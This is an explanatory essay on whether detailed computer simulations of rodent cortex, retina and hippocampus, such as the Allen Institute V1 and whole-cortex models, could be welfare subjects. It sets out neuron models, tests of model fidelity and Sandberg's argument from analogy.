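# The welfare status of existing simulations of cortex, retina and hippocampus

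## What these simulations are and what it would take for one to have welfare

Neuroscientists have built cell-by-cell computer simulations of patches of rat and mouse cortex, the retina, and part of the hippocampus, a structure mammals need to form memories. Each simulation calculates the activity of thousands or millions of model nerve cells in steps of a fraction of a millisecond. Researchers use them to test ideas about brain circuits that would be slow or impossible to test in an animal. In living animals, these circuits take part in seeing, touching and remembering, which raises the question of whether a simulation could feel anything, and whether what it felt could be good or bad for it.

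### Neurons, synapses and time steps

A neuron is a cell that signals with electricity. Pumps and channels in its membrane keep the inside roughly 70 millivolts below the outside. Input from other cells arrives mostly on the dendrites, a tree of fine branches, and raises or lowers this voltage slightly. If the voltage passes a threshold, more channels open and the voltage jumps, then falls back within a millisecond or two. This jump, called a spike, travels along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to the next. At most synapses in a mammal's brain, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. Neuromodulators such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline change how whole populations of neurons respond.

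The cortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain. In most areas it has six layers, which differ in their cells and in where those cells send their axons. Most signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the cortex sends axons back to the thalamus. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the mouse neocortex at about 8.6 million neurons, out of some 70 million in the whole brain. A cortical column, as modellers use the term, is a small block running through all the layers, about a third of a cubic millimetre in volume. Many of its connections carry activity back into the same circuit, which is called recurrence. Feedback, by contrast, refers to signals that later brain regions send back to earlier ones.

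To simulate any of this, a program turns it into numbers and updates them. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, write the general scheme as

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

where x is the state (every voltage, every channel setting, every synapse), I is the input, f is the rule that turns the present state into the next one, and g reads off the output. The simplest common rule for a spiking cell is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the membrane as a leaky container for charge:

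u(t+Δt) = u(t) + (Δt/τ) · [u_rest − u(t) + R·I(t)]

Here u is the voltage, u_rest the resting voltage, R the membrane's resistance, I(t) the incoming current, and τ a constant that sets how fast charge leaks away. When u crosses the threshold, the program records a spike, resets u and passes a signal to every cell downstream. For example, a cell might have a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 millivolts, a τ of 20 milliseconds and a steady input, RI(t), of 30 millivolts. If the program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the first step raises the voltage by 0.15 millivolts, and the cell fires after about 220 steps, or 22 milliseconds of simulated time.

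A cell of this sort is a point neuron, which has one voltage and a rule for firing but no shape. It requires as few as 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond, according to figures collected by Zanichelli and colleagues. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which follow the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels, require from a few hundred to well over a thousand. A compartment model divides the neuron into many small electrical segments that follow the cell's branching shape. Each segment has its own voltage, and current flows between neighbours, so a distant branch can produce a local electrical event. Some such models have thousands of segments per cell, though two to five may be enough for many purposes.

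Models of synapses also vary in detail. A crude model represents a synapse as a fixed number that sets the size of each spike's effect on the receiving neuron. Better ones include a store of transmitter that runs down with use and refills within seconds. Fewer models include the slow changes in strength that neuroscientists think underlie learning.

Four families of simulation matter for the question of welfare. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss research programme, built compartment models of rat somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The Allen Institute in Seattle combined compartment models and point neurons to simulate mouse visual cortex, and has also worked on the whole mouse cortex. Retina simulations take a pattern of light and compute the spikes that the eye would send along the optic nerve. Full-scale simulations of CA1, one region of the hippocampus, contain about as many neurons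 as the real region.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use the scheme above to distinguish simulation from emulation, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. A program simulates a system if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the system only if its update rule f is also the same as the original's, apart from a relabelling of the state. They also say, more loosely, that an emulation has all the relevant properties of the original and a simulation has only some. They call the question of which properties are relevant "a crucial issue" and leave it open.

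Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain.

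The existing models of cortex, retina and hippocampus are simulations in this vocabulary, although the more detailed ones are closer to emulations than the word suggests. Blue Brain's researchers built their models up from cell shapes, ion channels and synapses, as one would build an emulation, rather than fitting a black box to recordings. But they lacked the data to complete an emulation. They had no wiring diagram, so they placed connections where axons and dendrites came close together and then pruned them to match measured synapse densities. The resulting wiring is statistically plausible but does not match that of any real rat.

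Different settings of cells and synapses can produce much the same activity, so a good match with recordings does not show that the model has the right mechanism. The Allen Institute, for example, matched its visual cortex model to firing rates and direction preferences recorded in mice. A later study found that the model did not reproduce the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex, and improved the match by changing connection strengths and adding feedback.

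Zanichelli and colleagues grade biological detail on seven separate scales, because a model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another. The scales are wiring, share of the brain's neurons, variety of cell types, plasticity, detail within each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution. The cortical models do well on detail within each neuron and time resolution, but badly on share of the brain's neurons and on neuromodulation, which modellers still mostly leave out. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project, compares 12 landmark simulations across a range of organisms and finds them similarly uneven, with connectivity modelled well but behaviour little validated.

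### Experience, valence and welfare

None of these engineering terms describe feeling, and Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their report, so discussing welfare requires other terms. A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if it has experience of any kind, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and valence is that good or bad quality. Pain has negative valence, and the relief when it stops has positive valence. Some neuroscientists use "sentience" for mere responsiveness to sensory input, but the word then loses its moral interest because it applies even to a thermostat.

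A welfare subject is a being for which things can go better or worse. Sentience is the least disputed way of being one, but it may not be the only way. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) allow that a digital mind could have some other basis for a claim to moral status. For a block of simulated cortex with no body, goals or plans, the alternatives look less promising than sentience, so the case for welfare rests mainly on whether it could feel.

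Three questions are easy to confuse: whether a simulation experiences anything, whether its experience can be good or bad, and how people should act while they are unsure. Showing that a simulation has experiences would not show that they can be good or bad. A simulated visual cortex might conceivably have some bare experience of light and dark without minding it, and then nothing could go well or badly for it through how it felt. People can also decide how to act before the first two questions are answered. They already take precautions against events they think unlikely, and how much precaution is reasonable depends on the odds, the stakes and how burdensome the precautions are.

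Theories of consciousness usually give necessary or sufficient conditions for experience, and the difference matters a good deal when the system is a fragment of brain. If a theory makes recurrence necessary, it implies that a simulation without recurrence is not conscious, but a simulation with recurrence may still fail to meet other conditions. If a theory makes recurrence sufficient, it implies that any simulation with recurrence is conscious, and perhaps many ordinary electronic circuits are too. Consciousness may also come in degrees, and Bostrom and Shulman point out that some theories, read literally, imply that very simple systems have at least a little of it.

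### Sandberg's principle of analogy

One way to proceed without choosing a theory is to reason from the original to the copy. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher who had earlier run neural network simulations as a computational neuroscientist, described how the problem first struck him. Switching off his computer one evening, he realised he was deleting a neural network and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he crushed by walking across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

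Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, turned this into a principle of analogy for the treatment of virtual animals. Under this principle, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, people should start by assuming that a brain copied into software "could have the same mental properties" as its original, and should give it the care that the original would be owed. Sandberg does not claim that an emulated mouse feels pain. He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer and have no easy way to prove it, so it is better to be safe than sorry.

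Sandberg told Ars Technica, in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, that the presumption holds "absent countervailing evidence", such as electrical activity in the program that does not look like the activity in the real animal. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that there was probably no consciousness, he said, but the simulation would then be close enough to the real thing to be worrying. No simulation running at the time worried him, though he expected that to change within a few years. He gave the interview soon after his paper came out, before the Allen Institute's visual cortex model of 2020 and the largest Blue Brain model, from 2024, so his reassurance does not cover them.

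Sandberg was writing about whole animals when he argued that if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is cruel in the same way to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. The existing simulations have no tail, damage receptors, spinal cord or brainstem. A program that imitates a column of rat cortex is therefore best compared with the same piece of living tissue cut off from its brain, a retina simulation with a retina outside the eye, and a CA1 simulation with a piece of hippocampus in a dish. Comparing any of them with the whole animal would credit the program with abilities that may depend on parts nobody simulated.

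Physiologists routinely keep tissue of this kind alive in a dish, and the Blue Brain team tuned its model neurons to recordings from slices of rodent brain. Unlike an ordinary slice, however, the simulations usually include background drive, which is artificial current or random spikes that replace input from the regions left out. In recent work, the Blue Brain team adjusted this drive until the network's spontaneous activity resembled that of cortex in a living animal. The nearest living counterpart is therefore a severed block of cortex receiving artificial input, rather than an ordinary slice or a whole rat. If such a block could be a welfare subject, the principle implies that its simulation might be one too; otherwise, it gives no reason to treat the simulation as one.

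It carries over only on two assumptions. One is computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the hardware. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's admission that brain emulation depends on functionalism and several other unsettled matters. He also reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's objection that the exchange between electrical and chemical signals in real neurons may be essential to experience. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, reject the assumption outright, remarking that a computer simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the machine. The Blue Brain and Allen models have little bearing on this dispute. If functionalism is false, running the right computation would not be enough to make these models conscious, or even a perfect emulation of an entire rat.

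The other assumption is that the copy is faithful, and this is the one in doubt for the present models. A faithful copy must preserve not just firing rates but whatever the original's experience depends on, and nobody knows what that is. *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) argues that a sufficiently fine-grained emulation would have all the capacities of its original, including conscious states, but concedes that the level of detail at which consciousness would appear is unknown. Sandberg hopes for what he calls scale separation, a level of description, perhaps voltages and synapses, below which finer detail makes no difference to the mind. Even if there is such a level, the present models do not reproduce everything at it. Their wiring is largely inferred, they mostly lack neuromodulators, and much of their input is artificial.

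An unfaithful copy might still have experiences, perhaps ones unlike anything in the original tissue. But the analogy with that tissue can no longer be the reason for thinking so. The argument would have to apply a theory of consciousness to what the program and its hardware do.

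## The Allen Institute models of mouse visual cortex and of the whole mouse cortex

Primary visual cortex, or V1, is the area where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The Allen Institute has recorded from V1 in dozens of mice while the animals looked at gratings, flashes and other images. Modellers can therefore give a simulation the same images and compare its activity with that of a living mouse, one cell type at a time. Researchers have measured in this way how well simulations of V1 match the real area, in some respects.

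Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the institute published their V1 model in 2020. Other teams have since added feedback to it, trained it on visual tasks and rebuilt it with newer data. In November 2025 the institute and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about forty times as many neurons as the V1 model.

### One wiring diagram, two kinds of neuron

The 2020 model represents a cylinder of cortex about 1.7 millimetres across and 0.86 millimetres deep, and contains 230,924 neurons. The Allen Institute built two versions with the same wiring diagram, so each neuron in one has a counterpart in the other with the same position and connections. In the compartment version, 51,978 compartment models fill a core with a radius of 400 micrometres, and 178,946 point neurons form a ring around it. The ring gives cells near the edge of the core neighbours to exchange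 signals with. The other version uses only point neurons.

Every cell belongs to one of 17 classes. The model merges layers 2 and 3. This merged layer and layers 4, 5 and 6 each have one excitatory class and three inhibitory ones, and layer 1 has a single inhibitory class. About 85 per cent of the cells are excitatory. The team filled these classes using just over a hundred templates, each fitted to recordings from a real neuron. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (Chen, Scherr and Maass, 2022) gives the number of point-neuron templates as 111, so the full cylinder contains an average of roughly 2,000 copies of each.

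The program randomly determines whether each pair of cells is connected, with a probability that depends on the cells' classes and layers and falls exponentially with the distance between them. Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues (2020), in *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits*, took the connection probabilities, synaptic strengths, signal delays and rules for where synapses sit on the dendrites from a survey of the published literature. Like Blue Brain's models, the result is not a copy of any individual animal's cortex.

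In the compartment models, the cell bodies contain Hodgkin–Huxley channels but the dendrites are passive. The dendrites can carry and leak current, but they cannot produce electrical events of their own, unlike those in living cortical neurons and in Blue Brain's models.

The point neurons, for their part, are more elaborate than the simplest leaky integrate-and-fire cell. They follow a rule called GLIF₃, where the G stands for "generalized":

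C · dV/dt = −(V − E)/R + I_in(t) + I_1(t) + I_2(t)

dI_j/dt = −k_j · I_j,  for j = 1, 2

Here V is the voltage, E the resting voltage, R the membrane's resistance, C its capacity to hold charge, and I_in the current arriving from synapses. At each spike, the program resets V and adds a fixed amount, δ_j, to each of the currents I_1 and I_2. These after-spike currents fade at the rates k_1 and k_2. They represent slow channels that stay open after a real neuron fires. If both currents are zero, the equation reduces to the ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire rule, with a time constant τ equal to R times C.

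Suppose that each spike adds −20 picoamps to I_1, where the minus sign means that current flows out of the cell, and that k_1 is 0.01 per millisecond. After 100 milliseconds, about 7 picoamps of that current remain. If the cell fires ten times a second, the current from successive spikes builds up until it swings between about 12 and 32 picoamps outward, and the cell needs stronger input to keep firing at that rate. A GLIF₃ neuron can therefore fire more slowly under steady input, as many real neurons do, although its state is only three numbers, far fewer than a compartment neuron needs.

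### From a film clip to spikes

Suppose a film shows a black bar sliding across a grey background. The film first goes to 17,400 filters, which stand in for the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays visual signals. Each filter covers a small patch of the picture. Some filters respond when their patch darkens and others when it brightens, some for as long as the change lasts and others only briefly. They also differ in the speed of flicker they respond to best. The filters for darkening become active when the bar enters their patch, and the filters for brightening become active when it leaves. The Allen Institute's earlier *Layer IV model of mouse primary visual cortex*, which covered only one layer, used the same kind of filter to turn films that the institute had shown to mice into spikes.

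These spikes arrive at excitatory cells in layers 2 to 6 and at one class of inhibitory cell, and drive the largest currents in layer 4. An excitatory cell there has its thalamic synapses within 150 micrometres of its cell body. If enough spikes reach it close together in time, it fires, and the signal passes to layers 2 and 3 and then to layers 5 and 6. Recurrent connections carry activity back at every stage, and inhibitory cells damp it. The bar thus produces a pattern of spikes across the cylinder, strongest in cells that prefer the bar's orientation and direction of movement.

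In a living mouse, many of the large excitatory cells in layer 5 send axons to deeper parts of the brain, where their signals trigger behaviour. In the model, their spikes are saved to a data file and affect only other cells in the cylinder. Living cortex also sends many axons back to the thalamus, but the model's thalamic filters respond only to the film, so activity in the simulated cortex cannot change its later input.

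In a living mouse, V1 exchanges signals with dozens of other brain structures. The 2020 model represents the thalamus with filters and all the other structures with a single source of random spikes, which fires 1,000 times a second and connects to every cell. Since every cell receives the same spikes, this background input is highly correlated across the network, but Chen and colleagues found it too weak to affect firing much.

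### What the model matched, and what the team tuned

The main test used drifting gratings, which are striped patterns that move across a screen. The Allen team tuned the synapse strengths within the patch until its activity resembled recordings from awake mice. With these settings, the model's firing rates and its cells' preferences for particular orientations and directions were consistent with the recordings. This is good evidence that the measured anatomy is compatible with realistic responses to gratings, but weaker evidence that the model would respond realistically to anything else, because the team had tuned it with responses to gratings in mind.

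The model had mixed success with other images, and it responded too slowly when an image first appeared. Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023) gave it a harder test in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*. They used a bright flash filling the whole visual field and checked electrical currents as well as spikes. An electrode in the cortex picks up slow voltage changes outside the cells, which come mostly from synaptic currents. Researchers can use a column of these electrodes to estimate whether current at each depth is flowing into the cells (a sink) or out of them (a source).

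Most of the 44 mice with usable recordings showed a similar sequence. A brief sink appeared in layer 4 about 40 milliseconds after the flash, then a longer one in layers 5 and 6 at about 50 milliseconds. At about 60 milliseconds, another long sink appeared in the layers above layer 4, while current flowed out of cells in layer 4. To measure how much a pattern differed from the typical one, Rimehaug and colleagues calculated the least work needed to shift its sinks and sources to match. They scaled the result so that the most unusual mouse scored 1.

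The original model scored 1.84, so its currents were further from the typical mouse's than those of any real mouse. It reproduced the deep sink but little or nothing of the others. Every population of cells also fired too much, enough in layer 6 and among the fast-spiking inhibitory cells to make the model an outlier compared with the mice. Rimehaug and colleagues then multiplied the strengths of recurrent connections by factors between 0.2 and 2.5 until the firing rates fell within the range of the mice. The score for the currents improved only to 1.26, a remaining mismatch that the firing rates alone would not have revealed.

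### Feedback from a recording

The model's currents became realistic only when Rimehaug and colleagues added input from a higher visual area called LM. LM has denser connections to V1 than any other such area, and many of its axons end on the upper dendrites of V1's excitatory cells, where the missing sink should have been. With this input and some further tuning, the score fell to 0.41, well within the range of real mice. When the researchers switched the input off 60 milliseconds after the flash, the upper sink soon weakened and the outflow of current in layer 4 turned into an inflow. The final model still had realistic preferences for the direction of gratings.

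This input is feedback in the anatomical sense, because it arrives where axons from LM arrive, but the model does not simulate LM. Rimehaug and colleagues built the input from the spikes of 1,823 neurons that the institute had recorded in LM in living mice, and they took the thalamic input for the flash from recorded spikes too. The simulated V1 sends no signals back, so its activity cannot affect the LM spikes. In a living mouse, V1 and LM affect each other. In theories of consciousness that give feedback a role, feedback generally means this two-way exchange, and the 2023 model contains only the direction from LM to V1.

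Rimehaug and colleagues think other settings would probably fit too. They used responses averaged over trials, although firing rates and currents in V1 change with an animal's arousal and running speed, so the model represents V1 in an average state. Simulating one second of activity takes about 90 minutes on 384 processor cores, which is about 5,400 times slower than real time. Each trial in the study lasted three quarters of a second.

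### How much the extra detail matters

Billeh's team compared distributions of firing rates and found that the compartment and all-point versions of the 2020 model performed similarly. On the face of it, this suggests that the shape of neurons makes little difference to what a patch of cortex does. It would also give some support to Sandberg's hope that there is a level of description below which finer detail does not matter to the mind.

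The comparison shows less than that, partly because of how the team made the cells. In *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models*, Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2019) fitted the compartment models and the point neurons to the same recordings of single cells, so the two should produce similar spikes. The compartment models also have passive dendrites, so the comparison could not show what active dendrites would have added.

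The choice of firing rates as the measure matters even more. In the compartment version, Rimehaug and colleagues moved all the excitatory synapses on the layer 4 excitatory cells to the lower dendrites. Those cells then contributed about twice as much to the pattern of currents, and the pattern changed shape, but their firing rate stayed essentially the same. Changing the strengths of synapses instead altered the firing rates and left the pattern of currents nearly the same. The two were not fully independent, since moving the synapses to the upper dendrites lowered the firing rate somewhat. Still, two circuits can fire alike while quite different currents flow inside their cells. A point neuron has no such pattern, because current enters and leaves it at the same place.

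If experience depends only on the pattern of spikes, the compartment version's extra arithmetic gives little more reason for concern than the all-point version does. If experience depends on currents in dendrites or the electric fields around cells, the all-point version omits them. The compartment version computes them, but whether computing a field is as good as having one is part of the dispute about functionalism. The two versions' similar firing rates cannot decide between these possibilities, because the comparison looked only at spikes.

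The all-point version is much easier to work with, and most of the later research uses point neurons. For example, *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* used all 230,924 point neurons, with access to every cell's synaptic currents, to study how each layer reacts when the visual scene suddenly starts to move.

### What training adds

The 2020 model responds to images, but with its original synaptic strengths it performed close to chance on five visual tasks, for which chance averages 42 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the 51,978 neurons of the model's core, in point-neuron form. Four of the tasks resemble ones that experimenters have given to mice, and the fifth was recognising handwritten digits. For each possible answer, the researchers chose a group of 30 excitatory cells in layer 5, and they counted whichever group fired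 most as the network's decision.

They then trained it the way engineers train artificial neural networks. The program ran the model on a batch of images, calculated an error from its wrong answers and unrealistically high firing rates, worked out how each synaptic strength had contributed to the error, and changed each strength slightly to reduce the error. Because spikes are all-or-nothing, the error cannot be differentiated exactly, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. They did not add or remove connections, or allow excitatory synapses to become inhibitory or the reverse. After 16 passes through the training material, average accuracy was 94.28 per cent.

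| Task | Trained model | Mice in similar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart gratings of slightly different orientation | 93% | about 83% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 92% | not tested |
| Noticing a change of natural image | 92% | about 73–77% |
| Noticing a change of grating | 95% | about 60% |
| Judging whether more cues appeared on the left or right | 99% | about 85% |

The figures show that the connections of V1, with suitable strengths, can hold information long enough to compare one image with the next. They are not evidence that the model sees better than a mouse, because the mice had to cope with longer delays. The trained model still performed well with kinds of noise that were absent from its training, and its neurons fired about four times a second on average.

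Much of the information was already in the untrained network. Without changing the model, Chen and colleagues trained an external program to read all 51,978 cells at once, and it reached 87 per cent accuracy. They caution that a program with so many inputs can do much of the computation itself. A program trained on only the small groups of cells in layer 5 reached 54 per cent. So training the network mainly taught it to bring the relevant information to the cells that would have to send it on.

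Chen and colleagues explain why the original model lacked this ability. Its builders knew roughly the average strength of a synapse between two types of cell and how much the strengths varied, and they drew individual values accordingly. In a living brain, plasticity adjusts synapses one by one, so the strength of each comes to depend on the strengths of others, and averages don't capture those relations. Training adds such relations to the model, though not necessarily the same ones a mouse would acquire. It also moved the model away from its data. For example, the median strength of the inhibitory synapses rose from 0.03 to 4.80 picoamps.

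Training therefore gave the simulation a function, which makes it a somewhat better candidate for a mind than a patch of merely active tissue, on views that identify mental states by what they do. But a separate program outside the simulated tissue computed the error and changed the synapses, and no simulated cell received any signal that an answer was right or wrong. The synaptic strengths were fixed during later tests, so nothing the network processed then could have a lasting effect on it.

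*Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's current model of V1, which has about 67,000 point neurons and was trained to reproduce recorded activity rather than to perform tasks. It draws on data that the 2020 model lacked, including wiring traced with electron microscopes and direct measurements of the synapses between pairs of cells. The whole simulator is differentiable, which means the program can calculate how a small change in any synaptic strength would change the activity, and adjust that strength in the direction that reduces the error. In the public code, which JavierGalvan9 maintains as *V1_GLIF_model*, the error combines departures from target firing rates, voltages, synchrony and orientation preferences. The background drive now comes from 100 random sources instead of one.

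Ito and colleagues trained the model only on short responses to drifting gratings, yet it also responded realistically to gratings of new contrasts and to natural scenes. This improves on the 2020 model, which had uneven success with new images. Training takes between 6.5 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor, according to different versions of the paper, so a university laboratory can train many copies.

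An experiment by Ito and colleagues shows that a network can match recordings of neural activity and still have the wrong wiring. The model normally keeps the distribution of its synaptic strengths close to what biologists have measured. When they removed this constraint, training could still produce the right activity, but the rules of connection that had emerged in the constrained model broke down. The difference in wiring matters if experience depends on how cells affect one another and not just on when they fire.

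### The whole mouse cortex on Fugaku

All these models represent a small piece of one area, but in November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the entire mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The project was a collaboration between the Allen Institute and a group in Tokyo. The group's announcement, the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), gives the simulation's size as almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 interconnected regions. The title of the scientific paper gives 9 million neurons. Whether this is as many as a real mouse cortex contains depends on the estimate used. Zanichelli and colleagues put the mouse neocortex at 8.6 million neurons, but Hawrylycz (2016) gives 14 million.

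Earlier simulations had as many neurons as the Fugaku simulation. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) recounts that IBM's C2 simulator ran 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each on a much older machine, and that later versions reached 1.6 billion neurons. Those simulations used point neurons. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the work, told GeekWire that each neuron in the Fugaku simulation is instead a compartment model with hundreds of segments. The university's Japanese announcement mentions 15 kinds of ion channel and a calcium level that changes inside each cell.

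Even so, more detailed neuron models exist. These neurons are of a type called "perisomatic" in Neulite, the software that ran them, meaning that their active channels are at or near the cell body. They belong to the same family as the compartment neurons in the V1 model. The Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* explains that its modellers fit such neurons to the firing of individual real cells and to reconstructions of their branches. The team based the connections between regions on the institute's atlas of where axons run in the mouse brain. Each neuron has about 2,900 synapses on average, fewer than half as many as in the old C2 model.

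Fugaku took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of the cortex's activity, using 145,728 nodes, nearly the whole machine. Arkhipov said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, and the V1 model is an example.

The network ran in a resting state, with spontaneous activity and no task. It represents only the cortex, so input from the thalamus and other subcortical regions could be represented only by artificial drive. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the whole-cortex simulations have no very detailed representation of sensory input, no plasticity and no neuromodulators, and that improving any of these would take far more data than anyone has. Unlike every version of the V1 model, the network includes the higher visual areas along with V1. Activity can pass from V1 to those areas and back, so the simulation contains the loop that Rimehaug and colleagues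 had to complete with a recording. But it has so little sensory input that the loop can carry hardly any information about the outside world.

The institutes' announcements report no comparison of the whole-cortex simulation's activity with recordings from living animals. The Allen Institute calls the simulation a "proof-of-concept", and Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model can run on a supercomputer and still be unfinished or wrong. He said the team had shown that such simulations are technically feasible. There is better evidence that the small V1 model is a faithful copy of its piece of tissue, because researchers have compared it with dozens of mice, found that it fell short and corrected it. So far, there is very little evidence on which to base the argument from analogy for the whole-cortex model. Its size might count in its favour on a theory in which the extent and organisation of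 a network matter, but size is not evidence that the model does what a mouse's cortex does.

The Allen Institute hopes to use the model to study Alzheimer's disease, epilepsy and consciousness. In the long term, it aims to simulate the whole mouse brain and eventually a human one. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model of an entire macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku.

### A larger simulation in 2026

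A simulation with much simpler cells has already run with about as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen to simulate 100 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of which represent the cortex. An earlier Chinese project had simulated the same number of neurons with about half as many synapses.

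The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire cells. Feng and colleagues divided the cortex into 18,432 blocks of a little under 900,000 neurons each. They estimated the number of cells in each block from brain scans, and the connections between blocks from scans that show the paths of nerve fibres. The anatomy within blocks is generic. Each block contains a standard small circuit, with synaptic strengths and delays drawn at random and random spikes as background drive. The other 70 billion neurons represent the cerebellum, the brainstem and the rest of the brain in only 1,536 blocks of about 46 million neurons each. The model therefore nominally has a brainstem, but it has little of the fine structure that distinguishes a brainstem from other groups of neurons.

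The model's synapses never change, whereas a mouse's synapses change throughout its life. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because they judged that there was too little evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain. The omission also saves memory, because their software can regenerate a synapse from a random seed whenever a spike arrives instead of storing it. This would not work if the synapses could change.

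Feng and colleagues ran the model in a normal condition and in one meant to resemble epilepsy, in which the excitatory cells fired in irregular clusters. Sandberg said that seizure-like activity in a simulation would worry him as a sign that it was close to a real brain, but here it is weak evidence of that. Feng and colleagues illustrated the two conditions with 5,638 neurons from four blocks, and they acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record from people.

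## Simulations of the retina

The 17,400 filters that feed the Allen Institute's V1 model very roughly serve as a retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Many researchers simulate the retina itself, either to understand how it processes images or to design implants for people whose light-sensitive cells have died. Meister (2025) argues in *The Standard Model of the Retina* that scientists understand it better than almost any other part of the central nervous system. Some simulations predict the retina's output nearly as well as the variability of its cells allows, which makes it a good case for considering whether an accurate simulation of nervous tissue would be likely to feel anything.

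### From light to spikes

The retina has five classes of neuron. Photoreceptors turn light into a voltage and pass the signal to bipolar cells, which pass it to ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Horizontal cells carry signals sideways among photoreceptors and bipolar cells, and amacrine cells do the same among bipolar and ganglion cells. Most of these neurons vary their voltage smoothly and never spike, but ganglion cells and some amacrine cells do spike.

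About 100 million photoreceptors supply only about a million ganglion cells (Virgili and Marre, 2025, *Retinal processing of natural scenes*). Meister counts about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own circuit. Cells of each type tile the retina, so the optic nerve carries some 40 different versions of the same image. For example, one type may respond to brightening and another to movement in a particular direction.

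The sideways connections make these cells sensitive to contrast. A horizontal cell collects signals from many photoreceptors and opposes the signal from the middle of the group, so a bipolar cell responds to the difference between the light at its centre and the average light around it. Suppose that each bipolar cell in a row receives the signal C from one photoreceptor, minus 95 per cent of S, the average signal from the two photoreceptors on either side:

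B = C − 0.95 · S

If the light has a brightness of 100 everywhere, every bipolar cell has a signal of 100 − 95 = 5, which is almost nothing. If the brightness is 20 everywhere, the signal is 1. The signal is much larger at an edge between the two:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bipolar signal | 1 | 1 | −18 | −37 | 43 | 24 | 5 | 5 |

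At position 5, for instance, the neighbours average 60, so the signal is 100 − 57 = 43. Real surrounds are wider than in this example. The simulation in *Classical center-surround receptive fields facilitate novel object detection in retinal bipolar cells* spaces its cells 10 micrometres apart and makes the horizontal cells' field 300 micrometres wide, or about 30 cells.

A ganglion cell adds up the output of many bipolar cells, whose synapses often transmit increases much better than decreases. If they transmit only the positive values, a ganglion cell that collects from all eight positions receives 79 from the edge. If the same amount of light were spread evenly, at a brightness of 60, each bipolar signal would be 3 and the total 24. If the synapses also transmitted the negative values, the signals from the edge would add up to 24 too, and the ganglion cell could not distinguish the edge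 from plain grey.

Meister writes the general rule as

G_j(x,t) = Σ_i Σ_x′ w_ji(x′ − x) · N_ji(B_i(x′,t))

where G_j is the response of a ganglion cell of type j at position x, B_i is the signal of a bipolar cell of type i at position x′, N_ji is the cut-off, and w_ji is the weight of the connection. The bipolar signals come from filters that compare light across both space and time. With different weights and filters, and sometimes an extra term for amacrine cells, the same rule accounts for cells that prefer one direction of movement, cells that respond to approaching objects, and cells that fire near the front edge of a moving bar despite the delay in the photoreceptors.

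### Filters applied to film

Virtual Retina, a program by Adrien Wohrer and Pierre Kornprobst, converts a film into spikes. It applies a centre-minus-surround filter to the film, lowers the sensitivity of the bipolar stage when contrast is high, and sends the result to leaky integrate-and-fire ganglion cells with random noise. It can simulate up to 100,000 neurons.

According to *Microsaccades enable efficient synchrony-based coding in the retina*, Virtual Retina has reproduced a wide range of recordings from salamanders, cats and primates. It also predicted the spikes of a mouse retina more accurately than a linear-nonlinear model, which is a single filter followed by a cut-off. The microsaccade study simulated the fovea, the centre of gaze, using only midget cells, which make up about 95 per cent of the ganglion cells there. *Convis* notes that Virtual Retina's filters are limited to simple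 round shapes, whereas real connections are sparser and more selective.

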